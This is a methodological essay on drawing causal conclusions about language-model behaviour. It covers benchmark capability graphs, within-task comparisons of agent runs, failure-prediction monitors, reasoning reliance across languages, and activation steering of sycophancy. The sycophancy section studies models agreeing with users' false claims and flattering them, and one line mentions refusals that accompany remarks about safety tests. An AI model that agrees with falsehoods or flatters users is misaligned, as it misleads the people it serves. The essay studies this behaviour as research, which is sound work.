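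Despite its name, the general problem-solving factor must reflect differences in fine-tuning or merging, because the graph describes differences among models with the same base, and those models all had the same pretraining. Jin and colleagues instead say that pretraining mostly determines this ability, since BBH scores rise with pretraining compute. They advise developers with enough compute to scale up pretraining because the gains will spread to the other capabilities.

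Much of that variation may come from fine-tuning that damaged the models. When Jin and colleagues removed models that scored lower on average than their base models, the variance of BBH and MMLU-Pro scores fell considerably. A botched fine-tuning run could lower a model's scores on everything, which would appear in the graph as positive arrows from general problem-solving to the other capabilities. Such arrows would be weak evidence about what happens when a developer pretrains a better model. Jin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on BBH, but the score barely improved, so they have no experimental test of the arrows that start from the first factor.

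### What the instruction-following factor contains

The matrix $H$ shows how to calculate each factor from the benchmark scores:

| Factor | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General problem-solving | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Instruction-following | 0.93 | −0.24 | 0.77 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.27 |
| Mathematics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

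The third factor is almost exactly the MATH score. The second factor weights IFEval at 0.93 and MATH at 0.77, so it mixes instruction-following and mathematics.

If a developer trained a model on mathematics and raised its MATH score by 10 points without changing any other score, this formula would give a rise of 7.7 in "instruction-following", even though the model followed instructions no better than before. To raise the mathematics factor while holding the second factor and the other four scores fixed, the model would have to lose about 0.8 points on IFEval for every point it gained on MATH, which few people would call improving mathematics alone.

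The arrow from the second factor to the third therefore links a mixture that includes MATH to MATH itself, and some of the association between them comes from this overlap. The arrow's weight still has meaning, because raising the second factor through its own source in the fitted model mostly raises IFEval. But in the model, a gain in MATH alone counts partly as a gain in instruction-following, which is a strange way to describe training that improved only MATH.

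Subtracting 0.77 times the mathematics factor from the second factor removes MATH almost completely and leaves a purer factor dominated by IFEval. But the method only allows a capability's factor to be combined with those of earlier capabilities, so mathematics would have to come before instruction-following, the reverse of the published order.

### Checking the size of the arrow

Comparing the arrow with an experiment requires knowing whether its weight refers to the same factors as the matrix above. Random guessing scores practically zero on both IFEval and MATH, so their scores remain ordinary percentages after the leaderboard's rescaling. Jin and colleagues also publish the causal model from before their regression adjustment, and combining it with the matrix gives a second estimate of each arrow's weight.

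Before the adjustment, the rows of $H$ are at right angles and have length 1. From the published matrix, one can therefore work out that the adjusted second factor contains 1.248 of the original second factor, while the adjusted third contains 0.671 of the original second and 0.720 of the original third. In Llama-3-8B, one unit of the second source raises the original second factor by 18.90 and lowers the original third by 13.12. The arrow is the change in the adjusted third factor divided by the change in the adjusted second:

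$$\frac{0.671\times18.90-0.720\times13.12}{1.248\times18.90}\approx\frac{3.2}{23.6}\approx0.14$$

The same calculation gives source sizes of 5.7, 23.6 and 4.1 for the three factors, compared with 5.69, 24 and 4.08 in the published graph, so the units match. However, the arrow's value is about half the published 0.27. For the other three base models, the arrow's values are 0.17, 0.45 and 0.41, compared with the published 0.31, 0.59 and 0.54.

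The gap is between 0.13 and 0.14 in every case. The method cannot determine a constant shift like this, so the published graph and the published matrix appear to use slightly different versions of the factors. In the graph's version, the mathematics factor includes the MATH score and about 0.135 times the instruction-following factor. Both versions fit the data equally well, but the smaller weights are correct for predicting MATH scores.

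### The experiment with IFEval

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts and tested them again on all six benchmarks. IFEval has no reference answers, so they had GPT-4 write them, with instructions to be concise and do exactly what the prompt demanded. Training made three passes through roughly 500 examples. All the base models except Gemma-2-9B came from the fitted set.

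For Llama-3-8B, the IFEval score rose from 12% to 50%. Multiplying this 38-point gain by 0.93, and allowing for small changes in the other scores, gives a rise of 34.5 points in the instruction-following factor. The general factor hardly moved. The MATH score did not change, although the mathematics factor should have risen by about 9 points with the published weight of 0.27, and MATH by about 5 with the weight that matches the matrix, 0.14.

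The same calculation for the two Qwen models, including the small contribution of the general factor, gives these results, in percentages:

| Base model | IFEval | MATH | Change in MATH | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 to 50 | 5 to 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 to 50 | 23 to 28 | +5 | +9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 to 55 | 29 to 32 | +3 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 to 63 | 13 to 12 | −1 | none fitted |

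The predictions for Qwen are slightly too high, because the rise in the instruction-following factor includes the observed rise in MATH. Without the MATH rise, both predictions fall to about 7 points, which is still more than either model gained.

The Qwen models improved more on MATH than Llama-3-8B did, as the graph predicts. Jin and colleagues call the MATH gains substantial and say they support the arrow. That is fair for Qwen2.5-7B, but the Llama result is evidence against the fitted weight. Gemma's IFEval score rose the most, by 47 points, but its MATH score fell by one point. Gemma was outside the fitted set, so its result does not contradict the graph, but it is evidence against any general rule that following instructions improves mathematics.

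The Qwen gains are uncertain evidence because Jin and colleagues report one figure per model and no error ranges. On a test of 1,000 problems, the difference between two independent accuracies near 30% would have a standard error of about 2 points. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, but each fine-tuning run could give a different result. A 3-point gain from a single run could therefore be partly luck.

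The experiment also had no control group. Training on any short, tidy answers from GPT-4 might teach a base model to finish its solution and state the result clearly, even if the prompts didn't test instruction-following. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same number of GPT-4 answers to ordinary questions would show how much of the gain depends on the instructions.

The rise in IFEval may exaggerate what the models learned. Jin and colleagues don't describe a split between training and test prompts, and 500 examples is about the size of the whole benchmark. If they tested the models on prompts from the training set, part of the gain could be memorization. A smaller real improvement in instruction-following would also explain why MATH rose less than the graph predicted, so the shortfall doesn't decisively refute the graph.

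Llama-3-8B may have been too weak at mathematics to benefit from better instruction-following. It scores 5%, failing nearly every problem for reasons unrelated to formatting, and a wrong answer gets no credit for being better formatted. The linear model cannot represent this because it predicts the same gain per point of instruction-following at every level of mathematical ability.

For Qwen, MATH's strict answer format could explain the whole effect. Jin and colleagues suggest that models lose marks by misreading the problem or the required format, and they caution that gains on MATH after fine-tuning may partly come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematical reasoning. Regrading the outputs from before and after fine-tuning, and accepting correct answers in any format, could test this. If the gain disappeared, the arrow would reflect how MATH is marked more than how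 one capability affects another.

### Why released instruct models are weaker evidence

Jin and colleagues also compare each base model with the instruct models on the leaderboard, averaging over all of those that did not specialise in mathematics:

| Base model | IFEval after IFEval training | IFEval of instruct models | MATH after IFEval training | MATH of instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
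| Llama-3-8B | 50 | 53 | 5 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 61 | 28 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55 | 82 | 32 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63 | 57 | 12 | 17 |

The instruct models score higher on MATH than their base models in all four cases. But instruct training often includes mathematics, and excluding the specialised mathematics models does not remove mathematics from the other models' training.

For Llama-3-8B, IFEval training and instruct training led to almost the same IFEval score, but the instruct models scored 6 points higher on MATH. For Gemma, the model trained on IFEval followed instructions better than the instruct models but scored 5 points lower on MATH. At least in these two cases, the instruct models' advantage in mathematics must come mostly from something IFEval does not measure.

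The data from which Jin and colleagues estimated the graph also include the instruct models, so this comparison does not independently confirm the link between instruction-following and mathematics. If the models' developers taught the two skills together, the scores will rise together in both the fitted model and the comparison.

### Other choices of models and benchmarks

As a check, Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had only 65 and 94 descendants. The first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and performance on IFEval and MATH. The arrow from instruction-following to mathematics remained, with weights of 0.12 to 0.19 for the Llama models and 0.41 to 0.57 for the Qwen ones. They conclude that this arrow is more stable than the one from general problem-solving to instruction-following.

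They also suggest that this stability eases the concern about selection, which is that users choose Qwen models more often than others, perhaps because Qwen models respond visibly to fine-tuning. But the added models came from the same two companies, so if people fine-tune Qwen and Llama for different purposes, that difference would persist in the larger set.

Removing models that scored below their own base model had a bigger effect. The inexactness rose from 0.04 to 0.13, and the arrow from instruction-following to mathematics seems to have become negative for both Llama models. The figure doesn't make it entirely clear which of two weights belongs to this arrow, but under either reading it is negative for at least one base model. Jin and colleagues still describe the overall pattern as the same.

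Because this filter selects models by their average score, it may have created the negative arrow. Keeping the damaged models may instead create positive relations that have little to do with capability. Neither version is clearly right for a developer who wants to know what good fine-tuning would do.

On the first version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks and base models, the order was truthfulness, then general reasoning, then mathematics. General reasoning also precedes mathematics in the newer result. In a further analysis of three mathematics subjects from MMLU, college mathematics came before both elementary and high-school mathematics, which Jin and colleagues call counterintuitive. The inexactness was only 0.02, half that of the main graph, so a low score does not guarantee a plausible order.

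### Larger and more recent models

Jin and colleagues limit their causal conclusions to the four base models, and the factors fit some other small models badly. Using BBH to predict the general factor gave an $R^2$ of −0.2 for descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is less accurate than a constant guess. For the instruction-following factor and IFEval, the $R^2$ was −1.18 for the same models but 0.94 for descendants of Gemma-2-9B. The instruction-following factor can therefore track IFEval in a family where training on IFEval did not improve mathematics.

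Among larger base models, the descendants of Qwen2-72B had nearly the same score subspace as the original five. But the subspace for Llama-3-70B's descendants was at least 0.21 away from all five, even though Llama-3-8B is one of them. Evidently, the same developer and a similar recipe are not enough to preserve the pattern at a larger size.

The proposed mechanism probably applies less to frontier systems than to these models. A base model with 7 billion parameters can lose marks because it ignores the required format or keeps writing after the answer. A frontier system has had far more training in both instructions and mathematics, so it probably loses few marks this way, and further instruction training would correct little. Its mathematics might still depend on instruction-following in harder tasks, such as long proofs with many stated conditions, but IFEval and MATH would be poor measures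 of that.

The method would be difficult to apply. It needs many differently fine-tuned descendants of each of several base models, and these are publicly available only for open-weight models. A company could produce them for its own system, but if it is already training variants, it could deliberately vary the instruction data and measure the effect on mathematical ability instead of inferring the causal link.

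## Comparing runs of the same model on the same task

Jin and colleagues compared models that shared a base model but differed in their fine-tuning. Repeated runs of one model on the same task allow a stricter comparison. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can complete a task on one run and fail it on the next. A difference between those two runs cannot come from the model's size, its training or the difficulty of the task.

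Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used this idea to study why AI agents fail tasks they can do. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks where an agent works with software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, usually over about 20 turns. Each of 22 models attempted the tasks three times. Of the 2,286 model–task pairs with three complete runs, the model succeeded every time in 286, failed every time in 1,485, and had at least one success and one failure in 515. Lee compared the successful and failed runs within those 515 pairs.

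### Measuring deviation from the usual path

For each task $j$, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. If $C_j$ is that list and $T_r$ is the set of tools used in run $r$, the run's adherence to the usual path is

$$A_r=\frac{|T_r\cap C_j|}{|T_r\cup C_j|}$$

A run's adherence is the number of tools that are on both its own list and the list of usual tools for the task, divided by the number on either list. In one task, where the agent has to create a GitHub milestone, the usual tools are one that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. A run that uses all three and one other tool has an adherence of 3/4. The measure ignores the order of the calls and what the agent asked each tool to do.

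Lee built each list from other model families only, because a model's own successes would make it look closer to the usual path. That left 488 pairs with enough data. On average, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.077. This difference is small compared with the 0.17 drop in adherence when a run uses all five of a task's usual tools and one extra. In about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the usual path than the failed ones.

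The gap shrank to 0.036 when Lee ignored tools whose names revealed the kind of task, and to 0.053 after adjustment for run length. Pairs that share a task are not independent, because their adherence depends on nearly the same list of tools, so the published interval is probably too narrow. But the average gap was positive on 56 of 70 tasks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How the comparison removes capability and difficulty

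Write the adherence of model $m$ on task $j$ in run $r$ as

$$A_{mjr}=u_{mj}+a_{mjr}$$

where $u_{mj}$ is the same in every run of the pair and $a_{mjr}$ varies between runs. The first part includes the model's capability, the task's difficulty and how well the two suit each other. Let $\bar A^+$ and $\bar A^-$ be the average adherence in the pair's successful and failed runs. Then

$$\bar A^+_{mj}-\bar A^-_{mj}=(u_{mj}+\bar a^+_{mj})-(u_{mj}+\bar a^-_{mj})=\bar a^+_{mj}-\bar a^-_{mj}$$

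Comparing runs of the same model on the same task cancels the constant effects of capability and difficulty, so neither has to be measured. Across different model-task pairs, adherence averaged 0.665 in pairs that always succeeded and 0.525 in pairs that always failed. That gap of 0.14 is more than twice the gap within pairs, but it could come from better models, easier tasks or both.

Only pairs with both successes and failures contribute, so the result applies to tasks on which a model is inconsistent. If a model succeeds with probability $q$, three runs produce both outcomes with probability $3q(1-q)$. Lee treats the pairs that failed every time as gaps in capability, but a model that succeeds on one attempt in five would fail all three runs 51% of the time. With more runs, some of those pairs would show both outcomes.

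### Whether deviation causes failure

Lee interprets the gap as a causal effect, in which random sampling pushes an agent off the usual path and the deviation makes it fail. Lee argues that runs of the same model on the same task differ only in their random draws, which are unrelated to the model or the task. But adherence wasn't randomized on its own. The same draws determine all of the agent's choices in a run, including how it reads a document and what it writes in a file, and any of these could affect both adherence and success.

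Let $Y$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a linear approximation,

$$Y_{mjr}=v_{mj}+\theta A_{mjr}+e_{mjr}$$

where $v_{mj}$ is again constant within the pair, $\theta$ is the causal effect of adherence, and $e_{mjr}$ is everything else that varies between runs. Subtracting the pair's average removes $v_{mj}$. A regression on what remains estimates

$$\theta+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,e)}{\operatorname{var}(a)}$$

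The second term is positive if an early misreading lowers adherence and also causes failure in some other way. Suppose the agent misreads its instructions in half of its runs, and that 30% of those runs succeed, compared with 70% of the others. The misreading then occurs in 70% of failures and 30% of successes. If it lowers adherence by 0.15, average adherence will be 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. This equals the observed gap, which would appear even if the choice of tools had no effect on success.

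Lee considered a version of this objection, in which one early wrong turn decides the outcome, and rejected it because the gap appeared late:

| Share of the run completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in adherence | −0.002 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

The gap became statistically significant only 75% of the way through the run. It was nearly the same size at 25%, and most of the final gap appeared in the last quarter, which fits poorly with a deviation that builds steadily. An early misreading might not show in the tool names until the agent acts on it, and an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools because the usual ones have not worked.

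The last quarter also includes the tools that complete the task. In the GitHub example, the failed run never wrote the required file, so its low adherence partly reflects the failure itself, whatever caused it.

The checkpoints are also hard to compare. In that example, the successful run took six steps, while the failed run made the same first five choices and then more than 30 others, so the halfway point is step 3 in one and about step 19 in the other. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that checkpoints like these leak a run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working.

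Lee's other evidence for gradual drift is that a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call was unusual. Some of this could be repetition, since a subtask may need several calls to the same tool, and agents retried the failed tool after about 47% of errors. If deviations caused further deviations and eventually failure, runs that deviated earlier should also have failed more often, but Lee found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the time of the first deviation and success.

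### Restarting from a saved state

Lee acknowledges that an unobserved event in the run could cause both high adherence and success, and proposes an experiment. The tester would save runs at the 75% point and continue each one twice, once unchanged and once with a push towards the usual tools. Both continuations would share every earlier mistake, so those mistakes could not explain a difference between them.

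Saved states would also help to show where a failed run went wrong. Let $V_t$ be the probability of success when the agent resumes after step $t$. A tester could estimate it by resuming a failed run many times from just before its first unusual tool call. If $V_t$ is already close to zero there, the run went wrong before that call. If the continuations succeed at the normal rate, the cause came later, and the tester could then assign the next tool at random to see whether the unusual call caused the failure.

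He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of choosing action $a'$ instead of $a$ at step $t$ as

$$E[Y\mid h_{t-1},do(A_t=a')]-E[Y\mid h_{t-1},do(A_t=a)]$$

Here $A_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the complete record of the run up to that point. Given that record, only sampling noise determines the next action. So if the agent sometimes chooses $a$ and sometimes $a'$ from the same saved state, comparing the average outcomes after each works like a randomised experiment. This argument fails for whole runs, because adherence then results from many choices and from everything the agent saw in between.

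The log must contain everything the agent could see, the tester must be able to restore the software exactly, and the agent must have some chance of choosing either action. The last condition often fails. When He and colleagues resumed a coding agent repeatedly from ten saved points, its next action varied at only five of them. At the other five, they substituted a different action and carried it out.

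They then tried to measure the effects of steps in runs where the agent had to find the files relevant to a software problem, using eight continuations per saved point. Of 190 estimated effects, 5.3% had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and none survived a correction for multiple testing. Eight continuations are too few for most purposes, because if success and failure were equally likely, the difference in success rate between two groups of eight would have a standard error of 25 percentage points.

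Lee estimates that the observed gap in adherence corresponds to a 5.3-point difference in success rate. An experiment would need about 1,400 continuations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. But these could come from hundreds of saved runs, because testing Lee's claim requires only the average effect.

The practical benefit is uncertain until someone runs such an experiment. Lee calculates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This assumes that adherence causes success and that a restarted run would be as adherent as a successful one. Across all the mixed pairs, 49% of runs succeeded, so an ordinary fresh attempt might gain only about half as much. Restarting would also discard the 44.9% of these low-adherence runs that would have succeeded.

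### Judging a step in hindsight

Restarts take a lot of compute, so evaluators often give a language model the whole run, including the outcome, and ask it which step went wrong. He et al. warn that this can bias the answer, because the later steps are partly effects of the step being judged.

Suppose an agent searches a codebase carefully in half of its runs. In half of its runs, independently, it later gets a clear error message. It opens the right file if it searched carefully or got the message. Opening the file adds 40 percentage points to its chance of a working fix, and the message adds another 40 because it also explains the fault. The success rates are:

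| | Careful search | Careless search |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 60% | 40% |
| Runs that opened the right file | 60% | 80% |

Careful searching raises the success rate by 20 points. But among runs that opened the right file, careful searching appears to lower the success rate by 20 points, because every careless run in that group had the helpful message. Opening the right file is a collider here, since both careful searching and the helpful message make it more likely. A judge who conditions on opening the right file could blame careful searching for failures that it made less likely.

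A later step can also hide an early mistake by mediating its effect. If the agent misunderstands a request at step 3 and therefore edits the wrong file at step 18, the judge may attribute the failure to step 18, although correcting the misunderstanding would have prevented it.

To test for such a bias, He and colleagues had the same model judge 70 runs with and without the later steps and the outcome. With the extra information, the model blamed a later step in 59 runs, the same step in ten, and an earlier step in one. The average shift was 54% of the run's length, and two other judges showed a similar shift on a smaller set of runs.

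Part of this shift comes from the design. The judge with less information saw only the first 60% of each run, so it could not pick a later step. A judge that picked a visible step at random would shift by 20% of the run on average, and one that always picked the last visible step would shift by 40%. The observed shift is larger than either, so the extra information probably changed the judgement in another way too. But if the decisive mistake was in the last 40% of a run, only the judge that saw that part could find it, and the later verdict would be correct. A cleaner test would have both judges choose among the same early steps and show only one of them the rest of the run.

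### Predicting failure across tasks and within them

Mixing runs from different tasks can make a predictor of failure look much better than it is. The usual measure is the AUROC, which Nayan and colleagues also used to score the detection of tests. Here it is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, and guessing again gives 0.5. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues split the ordinary pooled figure into two parts:

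$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}}$$

The share $w$ is the proportion of failure–success comparisons in which both runs come from the same model and task.

In one of their examples, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. Its pooled AUROC is 0.90 because it ranks the harder task as riskier. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives all ten runs the same score, so it can't distinguish the runs that fail from those that succeed.

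With thousands of tasks, the comparisons within a task hardly affect the pooled figure. On 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models attempting programming tasks, the results were:

| Information used by the predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model's failure rate on the task, nothing from the current run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
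| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The predictor that doesn't use the run as input has by far the highest pooled score. In these data, $w$ is 0.00025, so even going from guessing to perfect prediction within every task would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0001.

Within-task prediction improved as the run went on, so the runs contain some warning of failure. Prediction was also better for weaker models. For Qwen3-Coder, a stronger model, a predictor using up to 20 turns did no better than chance within tasks, although its AUROC was about 0.67 when runs were pooled across tasks.

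Which figure matters depends on the decision. An operator with a fixed budget can use task difficulty to choose which tasks to attempt. In one simulation based on recorded runs, this solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. Stopping a run early requires predicting whether that run will fail. In another simulation, stopping became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but the early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds depend on the budget and benchmark, but they give reason to doubt a restart rule based on Lee's measure. Even when computed from the whole run, that measure favoured the successful run in only about 60% of pairs.

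### Confidence and reasoning in eight languages

Pooling can also hide a strong relation between groups. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how much models rely on their written reasoning in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the same multiple-choice questions in each language. An editing model then replaced a word in the reasoning with its opposite, and the researchers measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. A larger fall means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

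On questions that mainly test knowledge, average confidence and average reliance correlated at −0.97 across the eight languages. Among individual answers in the same language, the correlation was −0.01. Resck and colleagues call this a Simpson's paradox, although the correlation disappears within languages rather than reversing.

Both correlations can be correct. Let $K_\ell$ be how much knowledge the models lack in language $\ell$, and suppose that it lowers confidence $C$ and raises reliance $R$ for every question $i$ in that language:

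$$C_{i\ell}=c-\kappa K_\ell+p_{i\ell},\qquad R_{i\ell}=d+\lambda K_\ell+q_{i\ell}$$

The terms $p$ and $q$ vary from answer to answer and are unrelated to each other. Averaging over many questions almost removes them. The two averages then both depend on $K_\ell$, so their correlation across languages is near −1. Within one language, $K_\ell$ is the same for every question, so only $p$ and $q$ vary and the correlation is zero.

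Someone who pooled all the answers might see neither pattern. If differences between languages made up 5% of the variance in both measures, the pooled correlation would be

$$-0.97\times0.05-0.01\times0.95\approx-0.06$$

Despite this result, the cause could also differ between questions in the same language. Resck and colleagues propose that models rely on reasoning when they cannot recall an answer, and recall should vary between questions. Altering a word changed the probability of 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, so even in Yoruba most answers did not depend on that word. If confidence showed which answers a model could recall, it should also predict how much the model relies on reasoning within a language.

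The measure of confidence may be too coarse to show this. The researchers recorded it after the model had finished reasoning, when the median probability of the chosen answer was 1.00, so most answers hardly differed in confidence. Averaging over hundreds of questions can still reveal differences between languages that noise hides when individual answers are compared.

The correlation of −0.97 is also less reliable than its size suggests. It is based on only eight averages, in the setting where confidence explained the most. Across 216 combinations of measures and question types, the correlation between languages had an average absolute value of 0.47, compared with about 0.31 expected for unrelated variables with only eight points. The models also gave usable answers to 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, so the averages may partly reflect which models and questions remained.

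### What each level of comparison can answer

A correlation at one level need not hold at another, so the comparison has to match the question:

| Comparison | What it can answer | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the same tests | Which properties tend to occur together in the models tested | Size, shared ancestry, test preparation, the choice of models |
| Tasks attempted by one model | Which tasks the model is likely to fail | Tasks that differ in several ways at once |
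| Runs of one model on one task | Which behaviours accompany success or failure | An earlier event in the run, or behaviour that results from failing |
| Steps from one saved state | Whether a different action would change the chance of success | Too few continuations, or an effect that is specific to that state |

Comparing runs of one model works better for behaviours that vary from run to run than for capabilities. The model has the same capabilities in every run, so the comparison cannot show whether one capability depends on another. As an example of comparing behaviours, Zhuang and Aranguri compared refusals in runs with and without remarks about safety tests, although something earlier in the model's reasoning could have prompted both the remark and the refusal.

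## Testing a dependence by intervention

Retraining a model, as Jin and colleagues did with IFEval, changes many things about it at once. A narrower intervention is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it answers. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* to test whether agreeing with a user's false claims and praising the user are one tendency or two.

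### Steering agreement and praise

In experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, a user states an answer to an arithmetic or simple factual question and asks what the model thinks. The model shows genuine agreement if it repeats a correct answer and sycophantic agreement if it repeats a wrong one. Sycophantic praise is an exaggerated compliment to the user, whether or not the user's answer is right. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts when the user gave no opinion.

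For each behaviour, they ran the model on example conversations with and without it and recorded the activations $h$ at the end of each response. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that behaviour:

$$w=\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}$$

They then added a multiple of this vector at one layer while the model answered new questions:

$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Adding the vector also moves the activations along another behaviour's direction, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, so adding either vector moved the activations along both directions. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise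 direction's cosine with each agreement direction stayed below 0.2 in all layers. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

A small cosine doesn't guarantee that the behaviours are independent, because later layers could still combine the two signals. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore measured the outputs of three models. In each cell below, the number before the slash is the change in the behaviour they steered, and the number after it is the largest change in either of the other two. Both are in percentage points, averaged over layers:

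| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The side effects were small in the Qwen models and larger in Llama, where steering praise changed another behaviour by a fifth as much as it changed praise. Steering was selective only in some layers. Depending on the model and the behaviour, steering at between 11% and 63% of layers changed the target behaviour by at least 3 points and by at least three times the side effect.

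### Whether the two kinds of agreement are separate

The results for agreement are less informative than they look because of the starting rates. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with all of those and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement started at its maximum and sycophantic agreement started near zero. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down, the only direction in which each could change much.

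Suppose that a model has only one tendency to agree, and that it already accepts nearly all true claims and rejects nearly all false ones. Strengthening this tendency would make the model accept more false claims but could barely increase genuine agreement. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims but could barely reduce sycophantic agreement. Both experiments would show a large effect on the kind of agreement being steered and almost none on the other, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found. The results do rule out that steering towards sycophantic agreement simply made the model give wrong answers, because it would then have contradicted users who were right.

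A test on harder questions, which invite common misconceptions, avoids this problem. There the unsteered Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time and correctly agreed with true claims 6.2% of the time, so both rates could rise or fall. With $\alpha$ at 32 instead of 4, the changes in percentage points were:

| Steering | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
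| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

This is better evidence that genuine and sycophantic agreement are at least partly separate, though it comes from one layer of one model and the effects are small. Steering towards genuine agreement also raised sycophantic agreement, by about a third as much as it raised genuine agreement.

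In a further test, users pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two vectors had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic agreement vector and 0.10 with the genuine agreement vector.

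The evidence on praise has a different weakness, because Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise with a separate prompt. The model completed the phrase "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier rated the result. Steering agreement hardly affected the adjective, but this doesn't show whether a model that has just accepted a user's false claim is also more likely to compliment the user in the same reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural benchmark for praise.

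### What steering leaves untested

The results still make it unlikely that praise depends strongly on agreement while these models are answering. But the two could be correlated across models, like the alignment behaviours Petrova and Burden measured, because developers may train against both.

The same behaviours may change together under a different intervention. Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" as a whole, using examples that mixed several kinds. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each kind, so it can shift them all together. Training could also link the behaviours, since a model rewarded for compliments might learn to please users in general and then accept their false claims as well. Steering cannot test whether training has this effect because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

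The three steered models were all instruction-tuned and had between 4 and 30 billion parameters. In a larger model, or one trained differently, flattery and false agreement might share a mechanism. Anyone who reduces flattery in a particular model therefore still has to measure false agreement afterwards.

### Supplying the answers to earlier steps

Prompt interventions don't require access to a model's activations, so they also work on closed models. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) used them in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* to find out why multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text, fail at complicated tasks. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller tasks and drew a graph of which smaller tasks depend on which others. For example, to put events filmed by several cameras in order, a model may first need to work out each camera's viewpoint.

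Before asking the target question $X$, they put the answers to its prerequisites into the prompt. These were all correct ($a=1$), all incorrect ($a=0$) or left out ($a=\varnothing$). The model's capability in each state is its probability of solving the target:

$$\mathrm{Cap}(X;a)=P\big(X=1\mid do(\text{prerequisites}=a)\big)$$

The natural score is the result with no answers supplied, the intrinsic score is the result with correct answers, and the resilience score is the result with incorrect ones. Averaged over 12 models, the natural and intrinsic scores were:

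| Type of target task | Natural | Intrinsic | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

On cognitive tasks, the models failed 59% of the time unaided and 28% of the time when given correct answers to the earlier steps. With those answers, they did better on cognitive tasks than on spatial or temporal ones. Someone who saw only the unaided scores would conclude that reasoning was the models' greatest weakness.

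Hu and colleagues also supplied one prerequisite at a time. Their S-score is the share of failures that this removes:

$$S=\frac{P(Y=1\mid do(A_i=1))-P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}$$

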